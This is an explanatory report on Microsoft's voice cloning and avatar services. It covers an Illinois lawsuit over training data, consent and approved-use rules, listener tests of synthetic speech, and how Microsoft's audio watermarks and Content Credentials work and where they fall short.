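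Microsoft says it doesn't use a customer's training recordings to improve its own voices. This policy protects hired actors, but not the people whose speech was used to train the base model that Microsoft adapts for each customer. On 12 May 2026, seven journalists and audiobook narrators from Illinois sued Microsoft over this kind of training. They rely partly on a state law that requires companies to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a person's voiceprint.

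The plaintiffs' lawyers, Loevy & Loevy, argue in the complaint that Microsoft built consent checks for speakers with whom it had a commercial relationship and "built nothing" for the others. They cite VALL-E, a Microsoft research model trained on 60,000 hours of volunteer audiobook recordings by more than 7,000 people. VALL-E is not the model behind Custom Neural Voice, however, and the plaintiffs allege only "on information and belief" that Microsoft used their voices in its commercial products. They ask the court to order Microsoft to identify the sources of its training data and to destroy or retrain any models that contain their voiceprints.

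## Rules and watermarks for personal voices, avatars and newer voice models

In November 2023, Microsoft previewed personal voice, a feature that copies a voice without a studio or a long training run. According to *Azure AI Speech launches Personal Voice in preview* (Liao, 2023), it needed one minute of clean speech and produced a copy within seconds. The professional version needs at least 300 recorded sentences. Microsoft made personal voice generally available on 21 May 2024.

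A personal voice is quick to create because the model doesn't need retraining for each speaker. Software encodes the characteristics of a speech sample in a profile, and the customer sends the profile's ID along with the text for the voice to read. The voice can speak about 100 languages, regardless of the language in the sample.

Because each voice takes so little work to create, an app can offer one to every user. Haier, a Chinese appliance maker, told Microsoft that families could hear their relatives' voices from its smart speakers. Microsoft can vet Haier but doesn't deal directly with the families, so it depends on Haier to stop one user from copying another person's voice.

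### Shorter samples and newer models

Microsoft has since reduced the amount of audio it needs and extended the idea to faces:

| Date | Release | What it needs from the person |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Personal voice (preview) | 60 seconds of speech |
| July 2025 | Personal voice 2.1 (announced) | 5 to 90 seconds |
| November 2025 | Photo avatar (preview) | One photo |
| April 2026 | Voice cloning with MAI-Voice-1 | A few seconds |
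| June 2026 | MAI-Voice-2 | 5 to 60 seconds |
| By October 2026 | MAI-Voice-2.1 | 5 seconds |

The 2025 voice figures come from Li (2025), in *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech*. Microsoft announced the photo avatar at its Ignite conference in 2025. Microsoft AI, the company's in-house model division, builds the MAI models. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft expands in house AI push* (2026) reported the cloning feature in MAI-Voice-1, which can generate a minute of audio in a second.

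Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) recommends 5 to 60 seconds of audio for cloning, while Microsoft's Azure instructions from the same month gave a range of 10 to 120 seconds. On 1 October, Microsoft AI listed the next version of MAI-Voice among its latest models in *Our first streaming transcription model debuts at no. 1 on Artificial Analysis* (2026).

The new models did not bring new approval or consent procedures. Customers clone voices with MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-Voice-2 using the personal voice tools.

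At Ignite in November 2026, Microsoft AI announced seven more models in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). It now also offers MAI-Realtime-1, a model for spoken conversation, on its website.

### Approved uses of personal voice

Microsoft originally allowed personal voices only in certain apps and for dubbing entertainment. By July 2025, Microsoft had expanded the list to four uses:

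- **Applications:** the customer controls what the voice says. It can't read open-ended text or text that users write, and users can't publish or share the audio outside the app.
- **Film, TV, video and audio:** the customer may dub entertainment, but must keep sole control of the voices and the results.
- **Business content:** the customer may make product information, marketing and internal communications.
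- **Video translation:** the customer may create a synthetic voice for each speaker in a video.

The limits on apps would reduce the harm even if the consent check failed. Someone who cloned a neighbour's voice for a smart speaker could have the speaker announce that the washing was done, but couldn't use the voice to ask the neighbour's mother for money.

Unlike the list for professional voices, the 2025 list did not include telephone systems or accessibility features such as speech for people with speech impairments. It therefore did not cover use by patients who have only a short recording from before an illness, although they might benefit most from a short-sample model.

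The MAI-Voice-2 model card lists accessibility, telephone systems and self-authored content as uses. It doesn't distinguish which uses apply to cloning, so some may be intended for the model's ready-made voices.

### Apps that let users clone their own voices

In its code of conduct, Microsoft has extra rules for customers that offer personalised voices to people outside their organisation. Suppose a language app lets learners hear themselves speaking fluent Spanish. Its developer would have to do the following:

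1. Tell learners how the app will use, keep and delete their recordings, and what they may do with the voice.
2. Tell them, or have them agree, that they may copy only their own voice.
3. Generate a new script each time a learner records a sample, and block the use of existing recordings.
4. Have learners record Microsoft's consent statement, so that Microsoft can compare it with the sample.
5. Let learners withdraw at any time and remove their voice from the training data, the voice model and the app's voice features.

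The developer can meet the own-voice rule with a notice or terms of use, but needs technical controls to block existing recordings. The changing script makes those controls more useful, because someone with hours of a podcaster's speech is unlikely to have a recording of the podcaster reading a sentence the app has just generated.

The script offers less protection against a clone made with another company's software. An impostor could have that clone read both the new script and Microsoft's consent statement, and the recordings might match because both came from the same synthetic voice. Such a clone might not be hard to get, given the weak consent checks that Consumer Reports found at other companies. Microsoft's code doesn't require voice apps to check that a live person is speaking.

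Users of these apps have a clearer right to withdraw than hired actors, who depend on their contracts. But the right covers only people outside the customer's organisation, so it wouldn't protect an employee whose voice the company uses in its own training videos.

### Avatars of real people

A text to speech avatar is a synthetic video of a person speaking text that the customer supplies. Microsoft offers ready-made avatars without registration, but a custom avatar requires Limited Access approval. The person shown must give written permission and record a video statement acknowledging that the customer will use their voice and image.

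Microsoft's 2025 list of approved uses gives companies more freedom to depict real people with custom avatars than with professional voices. A company may make a digital double of its chief executive to promote the brand, but a professional voice for marketing must belong to a fictional brand or character. Custom avatars may also serve as virtual assistants, appear in entertainment, present writing by the person they depict, translate media, or help people with speech impairments communicate.

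Avatars for education and public announcements must be fictional characters. The announcements category also excludes news, as it does for voices.

### The video translation exception

Microsoft's video translation service extracts the dialogue from a video, transcribes and translates it, and dubs the video in the new language. It can use ready-made voices or copy the original speakers with personal voice. Li gives the example of companies that translate short dramas and want to keep each actor's tone and style.

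Microsoft's 2025 Transparency Note exempts customers of this service from sending Microsoft additional recorded consent for the people in the video, provided they keep sole control of the voices and the output. Getting that consent could be impractical, since a drama may have dozens of speakers, and those in an old film may be dead.

Customers who use the exception still need permission, because the code of conduct forbids impersonation without consent. A production company might have the actors' permission in their contracts. But without a consent recording, Microsoft has nothing to compare with the voices in the video, so it has to trust that the customer has permission.

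Microsoft allows customers to translate news and interviews after an additional review, and to translate government information broadcasts. If one of these videos shows a minister speaking, dubbing the minister in their own voice appears to break the ban on simulating officials' voices. Using a ready-made voice would avoid this.

It is unclear whether the exception still applies. In June 2026, Microsoft said in its personal voice instructions that every voice required the speaker's explicit consent and a recorded statement, but those instructions describe the ordinary procedure and don't mention video translation.

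The same month, Microsoft AI said of MAI-Voice-2 that "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible." The statement concerns a different model from the one Li describes in video translation, so it doesn't directly contradict the exception. But if the exception still applies, the statement would be wrong about Azure as a whole, because Microsoft could process a copied voice without any evidence of permission.

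Even for MAI-Voice-2, Microsoft's controls may not stop all unlicensed cloning, because a customer could lie on the form and voice matching can make mistakes. Microsoft can reasonably say that it prohibits unlicensed cloning and has measures to prevent it, but it has not published a test showing that those measures always work.

### Voice agents with a real person's face

A voice agent is an AI system that holds spoken conversations and can carry out tasks. On 18 November, Microsoft (2026) made voice agents generally available in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications.

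Microsoft's *Turn enterprise knowledge into a personalized voice and avatar agent in minutes* (2026), from 30 October, explains how to give one a real person's identity. The customer needs:

- a short, clean sample of the person's voice;
- the person's recorded consent statement;
- an authorised photo;
- a consent video of the person in the photo.

The customer also connects a set of authorised documents for the agent to draw on. Microsoft says it takes a few minutes to put these together once they are ready.

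Microsoft's demonstration agent answers questions about Theodore Roosevelt, but it uses a ready-made voice and face. A caption states that both are AI-generated and that the assistant doesn't portray Roosevelt.

Some of the suggested uses go beyond the 2025 rules. In the post, Microsoft proposes a training tutor with the course instructor's voice and face, and a museum guide based on a curator. The 2025 list allowed only fictional avatars for education and museum tours. It also barred personal voices in apps from reading open-ended content, which could rule out an agent that generates its answers during a conversation. Microsoft may have changed the list since then, and it describes the examples as starting points that customers should adapt to their approved use.

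Live agents also make consent harder to manage. Microsoft advises letting well-known speakers approve the script, but they can't do this if the agent composes its answers live. Customers can also update the documents or reuse the voice in another agent without recording it again. An HR manager who agreed to welcome new employees might later hear their voice explaining redundancy terms, unless their contract ruled this out.

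### Whether listeners can tell

Microsoft's listening tests suggest that people can't reliably identify these voices by listening. Microsoft AI collected 2,222 responses in a comparison across 11 languages. On average, listeners preferred speech from MAI-Voice-2 in 45.5% of responses and human recordings in 44%, while 10.5% were ties. The gap is equivalent to about 33 responses, which is small enough to be chance, so neither was clearly preferred.

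The test measured preference, however, and a listener might prefer a voice they recognise as synthetic. A later test came closer to measuring whether synthetic speech could deceive listeners. Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 2.1* reports that 50.3% of 4,000 listeners rated the synthetic speech as at least as human-like as real recordings. This figure combines results for the standard model and a faster version, and it counts ties in favour of the synthetic voice.

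According to the same page, two in three listeners picked a synthetic voice as the real one, but the page doesn't give the number of clips they chose from. If there were three clips and only one was real, people guessing at random would pick a synthetic voice just as often.

These tests, which Microsoft ran on its own products, don't show how well people would detect a clone of someone they know. A daughter might notice a phrase her father would never use, but the sound alone might not give the clone away. Listeners therefore need to be told that a voice is synthetic, or have some technical means of checking.

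### How the watermark works

An audio watermark is a hidden signal that software can detect in a recording but people can't hear. Microsoft said it was working on one when it launched Custom Neural Voice in 2021. In April 2022, Cui, He and Zhao described the result in *Introducing the watermark algorithm for synthetic voice identification*.

The watermarking system splits speech into high, middle and low frequencies and hides signals in them using several methods. A secret key determines how the system hides them, and the detector needs the same key to find the watermark and read its message. Each second of audio can carry 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion messages, so a watermark can identify which voice was used as well as show that the speech is synthetic.

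A stronger watermark is easier to detect after someone alters the audio, but it is also more likely to be audible. Cui and colleagues adjusted the strength using a model of human hearing. When judges compared marked and unmarked clips on a scale from −3 to 3, the average difference was less than 0.05.

They also tested whether the watermark survived common changes to the audio. The right-hand column converts their detection rates into missed clips:

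| What happened to the audio | Detection rate | Misses per 1,000 marked clips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Over 99.9% | Fewer than 1 |
| File compression | Over 97.8% | Fewer than 22 |
| Added echo | Over 97.0% | Fewer than 30 |
| Background music | Over 96.7% | Fewer than 33 |
| Played through a loudspeaker and recorded again | Over 95.3% | Fewer than 47 |

Re-recording was the hardest case, and it could easily happen in a real investigation, for example if someone played a suspicious voicemail on one phone and recorded it with another.

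Microsoft updated the watermark when it released personal voice in May 2024. The company reported an average detection rate of over 99.7% after various kinds of audio editing. Li repeats the figure but doesn't list the types of editing, so the rate for one of them could be below the average.

The test used only clips made with personal voice, so it did not measure how often the detector falsely finds a watermark in ordinary speech or in clones made with other companies' software. A clip with no detectable watermark could be a real recording, another company's clone, or Azure speech whose watermark is missing or damaged.

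Independent researchers such as O'Reilly, Jin and colleagues have found that some audio watermarks survive editing and deliberate attempts to remove them much better than others.

### Which outputs carry a mark

Microsoft doesn't treat all its synthetic media alike:

- **Professional voices:** in 2022, Microsoft offered watermarks on request, presenting them partly as a way for companies to protect their branded voices.
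- **Personal voices:** Microsoft adds a watermark automatically. It shows that the speech came from Azure and which voice produced it.
- **Avatar videos:** Microsoft adds a watermark automatically, along with Content Credentials.

Content Credentials record a file's origin and history, using a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. They can show a viewer that AI made the video. The record accompanies the file, so a copy made by filming the screen may not include it. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture or sound.

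Access to the detectors is also limited. Eligible customers can ask Microsoft by email to add watermark detection to their applications, and approved users can request it for avatar videos. The Transparency Note doesn't describe a public detector that a journalist or fraud victim could use to check a suspicious recording.

It is less clear whether speech from the MAI-Voice models carries a watermark. Microsoft doesn't mention one in the launch announcement or model card for MAI-Voice-2, its June 2026 Azure instructions or the product page for MAI-Voice-2.1. Speech from cloned MAI voices may well have one, because they use the personal voice tools and Microsoft says that personal voice output is watermarked automatically. The models' ready-made voices don't use the same cloning process, so it is harder to tell whether their speech is watermarked. The EU's marking rules now apply to synthetic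 audio from both kinds of voice, but these documents don't explain how Microsoft complies.
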